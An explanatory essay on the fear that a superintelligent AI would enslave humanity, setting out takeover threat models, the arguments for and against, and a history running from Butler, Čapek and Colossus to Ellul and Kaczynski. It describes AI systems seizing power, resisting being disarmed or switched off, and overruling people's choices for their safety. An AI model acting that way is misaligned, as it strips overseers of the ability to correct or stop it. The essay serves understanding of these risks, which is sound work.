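# The fear that a superintelligent AI would enslave or exploit humanity, and the arguments for and against it

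## What the fear claims and what would have to be true

Some people fear that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, would rule humans, force them to work or treat them as raw material. Versions of this fear are older than the electronic computer, and novels and films have made it familiar. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, use the term "AI takeover" for a wider group of dangers in which AI systems seize power from humans.

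Enslavement is one possible outcome of an AI takeover, but recent expert warnings mostly concern other outcomes, such as extinction or loss of control. *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (CBS News, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade above 10%. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, told CBS that an unrestrained race to build superintelligent robots would probably end in humans losing control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, expects "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Its position paper *The Problem* (2024) cites a public statement on the risk of extinction.

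### The basic terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of thinking. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Writers differ on how far a superintelligence must surpass humans. Under the definition in a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, an AI need only significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Tegmark's example is a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people combined.

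As of December 2026, nobody has built a superintelligent AI. In November, Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* described superintelligence as hypothetical, with no agreed threshold for its arrival. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November) also treats it as a future development. Existing AI is already very capable. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, which he had developed with the company's Claude model. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the groups behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof the next day. AI does less well at everyday research work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared data from inside OpenAI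 and Google with well-known forecasts and found that the tasks AI could manage there were much shorter than projected.

Saying that an AI has goals does not imply that it has feelings. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales counts a system as goal-driven if it selects actions because they promote some goal. Rendall and colleagues point out that a system can follow a dangerous strategy whether or not it is conscious.

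An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because doing so helps it achieve a final goal. If a trading program's final goal is to make as much money as possible, getting faster computers and staying switched on would be instrumental goals, because both would help it make more money.

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. The makers could specify the objective badly, so that the system does what an instruction literally says but not what they meant. Misalignment could also arise during training without anyone noticing. As Rendall and colleagues explain, training rewards a system for what it does and largely leaves open why it does it. Many different goals can therefore produce the same good behaviour in training but very different behaviour afterwards. A misaligned AI may still be harmless, while a system that faithfully served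 a dictator would be aligned in this sense and could do great harm.

### Four outcomes that "takeover" runs together

Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, argued that AI could defeat humanity in the sense that "we could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained" (quoted in a footnote to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He wanted to show that AI could win, and his argument didn't depend much on which of these happened. But an AI would need a different reason to do each of them, so the distinction matters a great deal when assessing the fear of enslavement.

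Subjugation means keeping people alive but under rule they cannot refuse or end. An AI might run the police, the banks and the food supply and let people lead fairly ordinary lives, but leave them no way to vote it out or switch it off. It might do this only to stop them from interfering, without wanting anything else from them. Bales calls power over people "domination" only when it is illegitimate. A basketball coach who sets the training regime has power over the players, but they have consented to it and gain from it, so it would be odd to call them disempowered.

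Exploitation means using people's labour, output or bodies for the AI's ends without regard for their interests. For example, an AI might make people dig copper for its data centres and feed them only as long as they dug. Human slavery combines subjugation and exploitation, but an AI could confine people without making them work.

Disempowerment is humanity's loss of the ability to steer its own future, whether or not anyone intends it. This could happen if companies, ministries and courts handed more and more decisions to AI systems that do the work better and more cheaply, until nobody could take the decisions back. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, in an abstract quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, argue that something like this could follow from gradual improvements in AI, without any coordinated grab for power. People might still live well in such a world.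 Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that large and healthy populations could remain permanently disempowered, where "permanently" means that no realistic way back exists. Bales offers a more remote case, in which humanity keeps the Earth and AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. The people on Earth don't obey or work for machines, but they have no say in most of what civilisation does.

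Extinction is the end of the human species. It would happen, for example, if an AI covered the world's farmland with power stations and the last people starved. Writers differ on whether the term requires every human to die. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes scenarios that kill "almost all" humans, and sorts them by whether a state, an institution, an individual, the AI or nobody intended the killing. Sienicki and Sienicki use the strict biological meaning, under which a disaster that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. An argument that AI would cause extinction in this sense has to explain why scattered populations could not survive.

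The boundary between exploitation and extermination is not always sharp. An AI that took human bodies apart for their materials would do both. Writers also disagree about which outcomes count as doom. In *AI Survival Stories* (2026), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use "loss of control" for cases where AI systems hold political control over humanity but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives, and "loss of autonomy" for cases where people can no longer make meaningful choices. In their terms, humanity can survive a loss of control but not a loss of autonomy, so a mild form of subjugation would count as survival.

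### The chain of claims

Anyone who concludes that a superintelligent AI would enslave people has to accept four claims:

1. An AI could become able to overpower humanity.
2. Its goals would not protect people.
3. Ruling or using people would serve those goals better than ignoring, replacing or killing them.
4. Nothing would stop it.

Philosophers have set out related fears in the same way. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the case for catastrophe into premises about what will happen by 2070, and Hadshar (2023) listed them in a table in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*. The premises run from the arrival of the relevant systems, through the difficulty of building ones that do not seek power in unintended ways, to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. A separate premise holds that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe,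 one that destroys or drastically curtails humanity's long-term potential. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, considers the period up to 2100. The premises there are that AI capable of disempowering humanity is possible, that incentives and failures of coordination will lead someone to build it, that aligning it looks technically hard, and that disempowering humanity would be useful for a large range of misaligned goals.

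The conclusion of these arguments is disempowerment, and they would hold even if people were of no use to an AI. For the fear of slavery to be justified, the AI would also need a reason to keep people and rule them or put them to work.

The claim about ability concerns power in the world, which takes more than intelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a system can excel at mathematics and have little influence outside the setting in which people use it. Its influence also depends on its access to tools and money, how freely it may act, and how long it can keep going. Superintelligence might not be necessary. Cappelen and colleagues imagine millions of AIs of roughly human ability in charge of weapons systems and large parts of the economy.

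The claim about goals covers more than misalignment, because an AI could share its makers' goals and those makers might not care about most people. People usually support the claim with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

The argument that an AI would rule or exploit people usually starts from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. Bales warns against moving too quickly from this to domination. Such an agent has reason to seek power *to* do things, which one party can gain without taking it from another. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, gets rich and the patients get well. Seeking power *over* people needs a further reason, and Bales names two. People's labour might be useful, which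 would be a motive for exploitation, or people might threaten the AI's plans, which would be a motive for subjugation. Even then, keeping people under control would have to serve the AI better than the alternatives. If a machine could do the work better, or if killing people removed the threat more easily than guarding them, the AI would have no reason to keep slaves.

The claim that nothing would stop the AI covers every kind of obstacle, among them its makers, governments and rival AI systems.

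### What remains if one claim is false

All four claims must hold for enslavement to happen, so its chance is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of each later claim, given the ones before it. If each of these chances were 1 in 2, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of enslavement would be 1 in 16. If someone then showed that people would be nearly useless to such an AI, the chance that it would do best to rule or use them might drop to 1 in 10, which would lower the chance of enslavement to 1 in 80. But the chance that an unstoppable AI would ignore, replace or kill people would rise from 1 in 16 to 9 in 80, assuming it is equally hard to stop either way. The two chances would still add up to 1 in 8. A good argument that an AI would not enslave people can therefore leave the total danger almost unchanged.

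Sceptics who think superintelligence is impossible, or too distant to matter, deny the claim about ability. They expect what Cappelen and colleagues call a "technical plateau", where scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. AI could not enslave humanity without the ability to overpower it. People could still gradually hand decisions over to machines, though, and an old line of thought holds that humans have already lost control of their technology. People could also do great harm with weaker AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race between the United States and China to build AGI might set off a war, even if no AI escaped control.

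Some people reject the claim about goals because they think a superintelligence would be capable enough to see what is right and would act on it. Others reject it because they are confident that engineers will solve alignment. An AI that gave proper weight to people's interests would not exploit them, but it might still disempower them by making every important decision on their behalf. If the AI were obedient, the worry is that the masters would be human. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by CBS News, fears that if companies did manage to control superintelligence, "a tiny handful of people" would command it.

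Two well-known arguments reject the claim that a superintelligent AI would benefit from ruling or using people. One is that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, so a machine without that history would have no wish to rule for its own sake. This leaves open whether it might rule as a means to something else. The other is economic: human labour would be worth too little to be worth coercing, or trade would secure it more cheaply than force. Many AI safety researchers also doubt that AI would enslave people, but they remain alarmed because they expect it to be indifferent to them. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill and drowns the ants, which the engineers neither dislike nor have any use for.

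Finally, the fear assumes that nothing would stop the AI. Some people reject this because they trust that humans would shut the AI down, that governments would ban the technology in time, or that other AI systems would hold a dangerous one in check. OpenAI appeals to the same kind of safeguard when it proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A failed takeover might still kill a great many people, even if humanity recovered. The safeguard would also have to last. Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive the next few thousand years, so they look for a ban on AI research that could hold for that long.

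## Machine masters in fiction and early warnings, 1863 to 2000

The fear of machine masters developed alongside the factories of the Industrial Revolution. In 1844 Benjamin Disraeli, a novelist and later British prime minister, wrote that "machines making machines" in Manchester filled the mind with awful speculation. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines that reproduce, treats this as an early sign of anxiety. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) then gave reason to think that machines able to make other machines might also evolve. Over the next 140 years many novelists and scientists predicted that machines would rule people, but they disagreed about why machines would do so and what they would want from their subjects.

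### Samuel Butler's machines

Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who farmed sheep in New Zealand, made the first extended case that machines would come to rule humanity. In June 1863 the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* published his letter "Darwin among the Machines", signed "Cellarius". The letter reappears in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914).

Butler argued that machines had developed far faster than plants or animals ever had, from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world. People selected among machines as nature selects among animals, keeping those that served them best and abandoning the rest. Butler thought watches might one day drive clocks to extinction in this way. People were also giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would be to machines what intellect had been to humans. If machines kept improving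 faster than people, he wrote, eventually "we shall find ourselves the inferior race".

Butler imagined machines that were always calm, had more self-control than people, and felt no jealousy, greed, ambition or desire for power. They would rule because they were superior, and people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people.

Butler also expected the machines to be kind. People on the whole treat their livestock well because they depend on it, and machines would depend on people to fuel them, repair them and build their successors. He thought people would probably be better off as domestic animals than in their "present wild state", and claimed that meat-eating had added more to animals' happiness than it had taken away. But this protection would last only until machines could reproduce without help. Butler pointed out that people had every interest in bringing that about, and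 that machines already helped to make other machines.

The letter ends with a call for "war to the death" against every machine. Butler expects the objection that nobody could live without machines any more, and answers that this would prove human servitude had already begun, because people had created something they could not destroy.

People's dependence on machines does not show that machines rule them, since people also depend on wheat without being ruled by it. The workers whom Butler described as slaves to machines took their orders from human employers. His argument does support a kind of disempowerment, in which people lose the option of turning back, and some twentieth-century philosophers of technology defended a similar claim in earnest. His comparison with animals also has a weakness, because breeders who select dogs for usefulness get obedient dogs, and machines that people select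 for usefulness might likewise become better servants.

It is unclear how seriously Butler meant any of this. He joked about "a fertile union between two steam engines" and found a vestigial organ on his tobacco pipe. *Babbage Meets Darwin* reports that commentators still disagree about whether he wanted to support Darwin's theory or criticise it. Butler later developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon*, and in the preface to its second edition he denied that he had meant to laugh at Darwin. He hinted that his target was another book, which he would not name, and that the machine chapters were an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". In a letter to Darwin in 1872, he identified the book as *The Analogy of Religion*, an eighteenth-century defence of Christianity by Bishop Joseph Butler. By then, at least, the first person to argue at length that machines would enslave people was presenting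 his argument as an example of bad reasoning that sounds plausible.

He had also argued the opposite. In "Lucubratio Ebria" (1865, roughly "drunken night thoughts"), Butler wrote that "a previous correspondent", who was in fact Butler himself, had been wrong to treat machines as living creatures that would triumph over mankind. He now suggested that machines are extra limbs. A spade lengthens the arm, a pocket-book holds part of the memory, and a railway train is a giant foot that five hundred people can share. On this view, machines can no more conquer humanity than a man's legs can conquer him, and the danger comes from their owners, whom machines can make far more powerful than other people. Butler observed that a rich man could attach many more limbs to himself than a poor man could, and he called the Rothschilds, a banking family, the most astonishing organisms the world had yet seen.

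*Erewhon* (1872) contains both views. The novel describes a remote country whose people destroyed all machinery invented in the previous 271 years because a scholar convinced them that machines would otherwise supplant them. The scholar's treatise, "The Book of the Machines", answers two objections to the 1863 letter.

One objection is that no machine can reproduce by itself. The scholar replies that red clover cannot either, since it needs bumblebees to pollinate it, yet nobody says it lacks a reproductive system. Machines already make most other machines, so they could reproduce as a group, with people helping them as bees help clover.

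The other objection is that a servant built for people's benefit cannot become their master. The scholar replies that each owner gains from better machines and would lose ground to rivals by giving them up, so people devote more and more of their labour to improving machines, although no machine has planned it. Meanwhile, their bodies weaken from lack of use. The modern account of gradual disempowerment by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues has much the same structure, with AI systems in place of steam engines. A second Erewhonian writer replies that machines are only extra limbs, but his compatriots side with the scholar.

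The narrator of George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879) imagines machines that don't need people because they supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They replace unskilled workers first and the most educated people last, and humanity finally dies out. The machines that remain are unconscious. They have no use for slaves, and they could replace humanity without wishing anyone harm.

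### What the machines want in four later stories

Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* introduced the word "robot", from the Czech word for forced labour. His robots are made of artificial flesh, and a factory sells them by the thousand as the cheapest possible workers. The factory's manager, Harry Domin, dreams of making all humanity an aristocracy supported by "millions of mechanical slaves". When American workers riot against the robots, people give the robots guns. Governments then buy them as soldiers, and the robots eventually revolt.

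Radius, a robot with an unusually good brain, tells Domin's wife, Helena, "I want to be master over people." But the robots go on to kill humans rather than enslave them, because they can do all the work themselves and regard humans as parasites. Their manifesto orders them to kill every man and woman and to save the factories. They spare only Alquist, a builder who works with his hands as they do.

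The characters disagree about what caused the revolt. Dr Gall, the factory's head of physiology, blames himself for making a few hundred robots more irritable and more human, which he did because Helena wanted them to have souls. Busman, who keeps the accounts, calculates that Gall changed only about one robot in a million, and blames the number of robots that customers had ordered. To succeed, the robots needed both the desire to revolt, which Gall's account explains, and the ability to win, which Busman's explains.

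The play also tests Butler's idea that people would be safe because machines depended on them. The robots cannot reproduce, and Helena has burned the only manuscript that explains how to make them. Unaware of this, the robots kill the people who might have reconstructed the method, and eight million robots die in the following year with no successors. Being useful to a machine protects people only if the machine knows they are useful and acts on that knowledge.

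In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, Alquist asks why the robots destroyed humanity, and the robot Radius replies, "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings. Read history." The robots learned conquest from their makers. Čapek complained that critics paid too much attention to the machines, and an online guide to the play quotes his reply that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

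In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947), machines take control because they care for people. It appeared two years after the atomic bombings of Japan, when Williamson worried that inventions made with the best intentions might end in disaster. Robots called "humanoids" arrive in a small town, offering a free trial and following a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, finds that his customers want refunds and his bank will no longer lend to him. The humanoids ask him to sign over his property in return for their service, and when he refuses, they tell him he has no real choice. They help the police, though one explains that no police force will be needed once every person is "completely supervised". They also plan to take over all driving, which they consider too dangerous for humans.

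Later in the story, the humanoids forbid ordinary tools and pastimes because someone might get hurt. If people remain unhappy, the humanoids drug them or operate on their brains. Underhill finally sits with his hands folded because he has nothing left to do.

The humanoids need nothing from people, so they subjugate them without exploiting them. The problem is their directive, which they follow faithfully. It requires them both to obey people and to protect them, but leaves them to decide which matters more. A machine that puts safety above everything else has a reason to overrule any risky choice, which includes almost every choice worth making.

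In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a computer takes over the world to prevent war. The United States gives the computer, Colossus, sole control of its nuclear weapons so that human panic or error cannot start a war. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, and the two establish a link. When the governments cut the connection, the machines launch missiles to force them to restore it. By the end of the film, Colossus has declared itself ruler of the world, promised to abolish war and solve famine and disease, and killed thousands of people to punish an attempt to disarm it.

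Colossus controls people because they might start a war or switch it off, which is the motive for subjugation that Bales identified. It has no use for their labour. The story also explains more carefully than most how a machine could gain so much power, since the government gives it the missiles at the outset and makes sure nobody can take them back.

The Wachowskis' film *The Matrix* (1999) comes closest to literal exploitation. After a war in which humans blacked out the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, the machines grow people in pods and draw heat and electricity from their bodies. They keep the captives quiet by feeding their brains a simulation of ordinary life in 1999. One of the machines' agents explains that an earlier simulation was a paradise, but people's minds rejected it and whole "crops" died. The machines therefore have a practical reason to give their captives tolerable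 lives, much as Butler's machines had a reason to be kind. The plot assumes that a human body could yield more usable energy than it needs to stay alive.

Of these four stories, only *The Matrix* makes the use of human bodies central to the machines' plan. Even so, fiction probably makes machine rule seem more likely, compared with extinction, than the arguments alone would. A novelist needs living characters who can suffer, resist and escape. A machine that killed everyone on the first day, or ignored people until they starved, would leave little story to tell. The number of films about enslaved humans is therefore poor evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

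### Scientists take up the idea

The mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had read *Erewhon* in his youth. In a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he said that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as Butler had described. In a BBC broadcast that May, he said that even if people could keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", humanity would still feel greatly humbled. He judged the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and expected that, if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

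Scholars disagree about how serious Turing was. Jack Copeland, who edited *The Essential Turing* (2004), called these passages "comic-strip stuff". In *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) the philosopher Diane Proudfoot described them as "gentle mockery" of people who were afraid of AI, though she thought the humour had a serious side. Others read them as satire on intellectuals who feared for their own status. Turing had written in 1948 that "intellectual people" had more to lose than others from admitting that machines might rival them. In 1947 he had told mathematicians that the computer was liable to replace the "masters" who planned its work.

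Turing could make fun of his audience and still believe what he was telling it. Every year from 1947 to 1951, he returned to the idea that machines might rival people, so it is hard to dismiss as a passing joke. But he gave reasons only for the claim that machines would become more intelligent than people. He did not explain why such machines would want to take control, or what they would do with people afterwards.

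Norbert Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour. Anyone who competed with it would have to accept the conditions of slave labour, so machines could degrade workers without ruling them. Wiener thought people who used machines to control the rest of humanity were a greater danger than machines that seized power on their own.

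By 1960 Wiener was also worried about the machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* he argued that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible. He suggested that many clever Greek slaves in ancient Rome must have controlled their less intelligent masters. He also warned that if a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, they should be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. Even a machine without resentment or ambition could do great harm by carrying out a badly chosen instruction, as Williamson's humanoids do.

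I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, explained how machines might quickly overtake people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough to tell us how to keep it ...".

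The argument depends on each improvement making the next one easy enough to find. If the difficulty of the problems grew faster than the designers' intelligence, progress would slow. Good also left almost entirely open whether the machine would be docile. In 1965 he wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", according to a biographical note that James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013).

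Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, thought that Good had avoided the most disturbing consequence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, he argued that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a superintelligence, but 2030 has not yet passed.

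Vinge also thought that extinction might not be the worst outcome. Superhuman minds could still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, for instance as components of larger systems, and he imagined some with a narrow devotion to their task that people today would regard as a mental illness. Earlier writers had mostly overlooked this form of exploitation, which requires a human-like mind but no body. The machines would not necessarily need existing people, since they might build such minds from scratch.

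Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, made the most direct prediction of enslavement. *March of the Machines* (1997) includes a scenario set in 2050 in which machines keep humans as labourers and breed them like farm animals. His main argument is that humans dominate the Earth because they are more intelligent than other animals, so machines will dominate it once they become more intelligent than humans, which may happen soon.

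Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires that whatever made humans dominant would do the same for machines. A machine could be more intelligent than humans but lack their hands, their large societies and their inherited drive to survive and reproduce. Dominance also doesn't imply slavery. Butler, Vinge and Warwick all compared people's future position with that of animals, but people pamper dogs, eat pigs, poison rats and pay little attention to most beetles. The comparison suggests that humans might end up at the mercy of machines, but their treatment would depend on the machines' goals and on whether people were useful or troublesome to them.

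### Slavery and empire as sources of the fear

Several scholars think these stories reveal more about human history than about machines. In *Intelligence: A History* (2017), the philosopher Stephen Cave traced a long tradition of using intelligence to justify power. Aristotle held that some people were natural slaves because they lacked full powers of reason, and European colonisers later claimed a right to govern peoples they considered less intelligent. Anyone who accepts that the cleverest should rule has reason to worry about a machine cleverer than any person. Cave suggested that this fear comes most easily to those who have been at the top, because they can imagine a machine treating them as they treated others.

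Kanta Dihal, who studies science fiction, argued in *Enslaved Minds* (2020) that owners in these stories want workers that can do whatever a human can do, but without the standing of a human. The more capable and human-like the machine, she argued, the harder it is to justify owning it and the more its owner has to fear a revolt. Gregory Jerome Hampton had already compared robots to enslaved Black Americans in *Imagining Slaves and Robots in Literature, Film, and Popular Culture* (2015). In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Cave and Dihal added that Western films and stock images usually make intelligent machines look white. They argued that white audiences find it hard to imagine being surpassed by machines that don't look white.

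The early texts give this reading much support. The word "robot" refers to forced labour, Domin calls his products slaves, and Radius says that the robots learned domination from human history. Butler wrote about mechanical masters as a settler in a young British colony, and his 1865 essay casually ranks "savage" peoples below Europeans. Turing said in 1947 that the builders of computers intended to treat them as slaves. The reading explains other stories less well. Williamson had the atomic bomb in mind, and *Colossus* is plainly about the Cold War, when a few officials controlled weapons that could destroy whole countries. Eliot's unconscious machines do not rebel or conquer anyone.

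If people raised on stories of revolt and conquest would fear intelligent machines whether or not the machines were dangerous, their fear is very weak evidence of danger, though it could still be justified. Good's argument about machines that design better machines is no weaker for this, since it doesn't rely on anyone's feelings about slavery.

If guilt about slavery can make people fear machines without good reason, thinking like an owner can also make them too confident that machines won't rebel. Slaveholders often told themselves that their slaves were contented, and in *R.U.R.* Domin assures Helena that it would be easier to make bolts and screws rebel than his robots.

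The history of slavery is also evidence, because it shows what some people did with overwhelming power over others. How much it implies about machines depends on whether they would share the slaveholders' motives. Slaveholders needed workers for their fields and mines, and had no machines to replace them. But colonial conquest did not always involve forced labour. In many places settlers mainly wanted the land, and they drove out or killed the people living on it.

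## The claim that humans have already lost control, 1954 to 2026

Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that if people could no longer give up their machines, their servitude had already begun. From the 1950s on, several philosophers and social scientists defended similar claims in earnest. If people no longer direct their technology, a superintelligent AI would only complete a loss of control that began generations ago. Some AI researchers now make related arguments, although they disagree about how much control people still have.

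### Ellul, Heidegger and Winner

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the most sweeping version of the claim in *The Technological Society* (1954). He wrote about "technique", by which he meant any consistent method for getting a result, so a filing system counts as much as a steam engine. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, explains that Ellul saw older techniques as limited and local. People used them in a few areas of life, rarely tried to perfect them, and fitted them to their own customs. Modern technique consists of all the methods that people have worked out rationally to be as efficient as possible, in every field of activity. Ellul thought it had six features that together put it beyond human control:

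- Automatism: people calculate which method is most efficient and adopt it, so they no more make a choice than someone who works out that 4 is greater than 3.
- Self-augmentation: each new technique creates problems that only further techniques can solve, so techniques multiply whatever anyone wants.
- Monism: techniques form a single whole, and people cannot keep the good parts and reject the bad. Ellul thought that nuclear research had to pass through the atomic bomb before it could reach the power station.
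- Necessary linkage: techniques require one another. Productive machines needed new commercial methods and cities full of workers and consumers, and the cities then needed town planning and mass entertainment to make them bearable.
- Universalism: techniques spread to every country and every part of life, including art, and wear away the differences between cultures.
- Autonomy: technical change drives politics and economics rather than the other way round, and efficiency becomes the standard by which people judge what they ought to do.

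Heystee concludes that technology is already "out-of-control", and that people who warn about a future rogue AI wrongly assume humans still control their machines. Heystee avoids the word "rogue" because it suggests an enemy, whereas most people contribute to the technological society willingly. Schools train them to be efficient accountants, doctors and factory workers. People also could not regain control by switching off any particular machine.

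One difficulty for Ellul is that a method is efficient only relative to a goal. The most efficient way to get to work depends on whether the traveller wants to save time, money or fuel, and the traveller cannot settle that by arithmetic. Ellul also made automatism hard to refute, because he did not count a deliberately inefficient choice as technical. But his claim that such choices have become too rare and too weak to matter is open to counterexamples. Germany closed its last three nuclear power stations in April 2023 although they still worked. Canada has run nuclear power stations for decades without building a bomb, although its engineers drew on research from the wartime bomb project.

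In *The Question Concerning Technology*, an essay also published in 1954, the German philosopher Martin Heidegger was more concerned with how people see the world. He thought that modern technology leads them to see everything as "standing-reserve", a stock of resources kept ready for use. A hydroelectric plant on the Rhine, unlike an old wooden bridge, turns the river into a supplier of water power. A forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather now works for the paper industry, whether he knows it or not. Heidegger pointed out that people had even begun to talk about "human resources". 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) gives the example of taking holidays to "recharge our batteries", which treats rest as preparation for more work.

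Heidegger stopped short of saying that technology exploits people. He wrote that people never become mere standing-reserve, a stock of resources waiting to be used, because they are the ones who put everything else to use. He also denied that technology was demonic or a fate nobody could alter. He feared that people would forget there was any other way to see the world. His essay therefore gives less support to the claim of lost control than its vocabulary suggests. It does describe well how an exploitative AI might regard people, as a resource, roughly the way a power company regards the Rhine.

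The American political theorist Langdon Winner applied these ideas to politics in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). In a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, he asked "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?" He wanted to know whether an advanced technological society has requirements that constrain its leaders, whoever they are. For example, any government of a country built around cars has to keep the roads open and petrol available.

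Winner used the term "technological drift" for how societies get into this position. According to The Society Pages, people commit themselves to large technical systems gradually, without realising how hard it will be to get out. He also described "reverse adaptation", in which, according to Mars Hill Audio, people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. A school that teaches only what a standardised test can measure would be an example. Ellul's defenders can therefore answer the point about efficiency by saying that people still choose their goals, but the tools they already have influence the choice.

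Winner did not think the situation was hopeless, and his remedy makes sense only if people still have some control. Penguin Random House, which sells the book, calls the remedy "epistemological luddism". It involves taking technical systems apart, or doing without them for a while, to learn how they work and how far people depend on them.

### Drifting into dependence

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea of drift to a much wider audience. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) quoted a passage from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage had troubled him before he turned the page and discovered that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw "some merit" in the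 reasoning of this one passage.

Kaczynski imagined that machines could do everything better than people. He argued that people would then lose control without deliberately giving it up and without machines seizing it. They would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. Eventually society would become too complicated for people to run, and they would depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

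Kaczynski thought that if people did keep control of the machines, a tiny elite would hold that control and would no longer need anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might kill everyone else. A kinder one would keep them healthy, give them hobbies and treat anyone who was unhappy, reducing them to the status of domestic animals. Butler had predicted much the same status for people, but with machines as their owners.

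The argument is troubling because it does not require anyone to be wicked or foolish, since each decision to rely on a machine is sensible for the person who makes it. But relying on a better judge does not always mean giving up control. Airline passengers cannot fly the plane, and most patients cannot follow a surgeon's reasoning, yet people can see whether planes crash and patients recover, and they can change the rules or go elsewhere. Dependence becomes much more dangerous when people can no longer judge the results or have nowhere else to go. When Joy discussed these fears with the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, which is exactly what worries those who fear a slow loss of control.

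In *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), the engineer Edward Lee compared technology to biological evolution. Lee came to believe that engineers are more like a source of mutations than the top-down designers they like to think they are, because existing tools, programming languages and software shape their products more than their own decisions do. Users and the wider culture then determine which products survive. Lee borrowed an example from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that builders of fishing boats in Brittany copied the boats that came back from sea. Bad boats sank before anyone could copy them, so in a sense the sea designed the boats. Lee suggested that teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did.

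Lee concluded that humans are not losing control of technology, because they never had it. But he thought laws and education could nudge technology in a better direction, as small nudges can turn a supertanker. Someone who can turn a supertanker has a good deal of control over it, even if it responds slowly. The teenagers who shaped Facebook also made choices, unlike the sea. Lee's argument works best against the idea that inventors control what becomes of their inventions, but he went further and called it "patently absurd" to think that humanity could collectively control anything.

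### Three meanings of lost control

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. People must be able to set and change their goals, and they need a working loop of observing, deciding and acting. They also need enough capacity to cope with obstacles, and the parts of their organisation must not work against each other.

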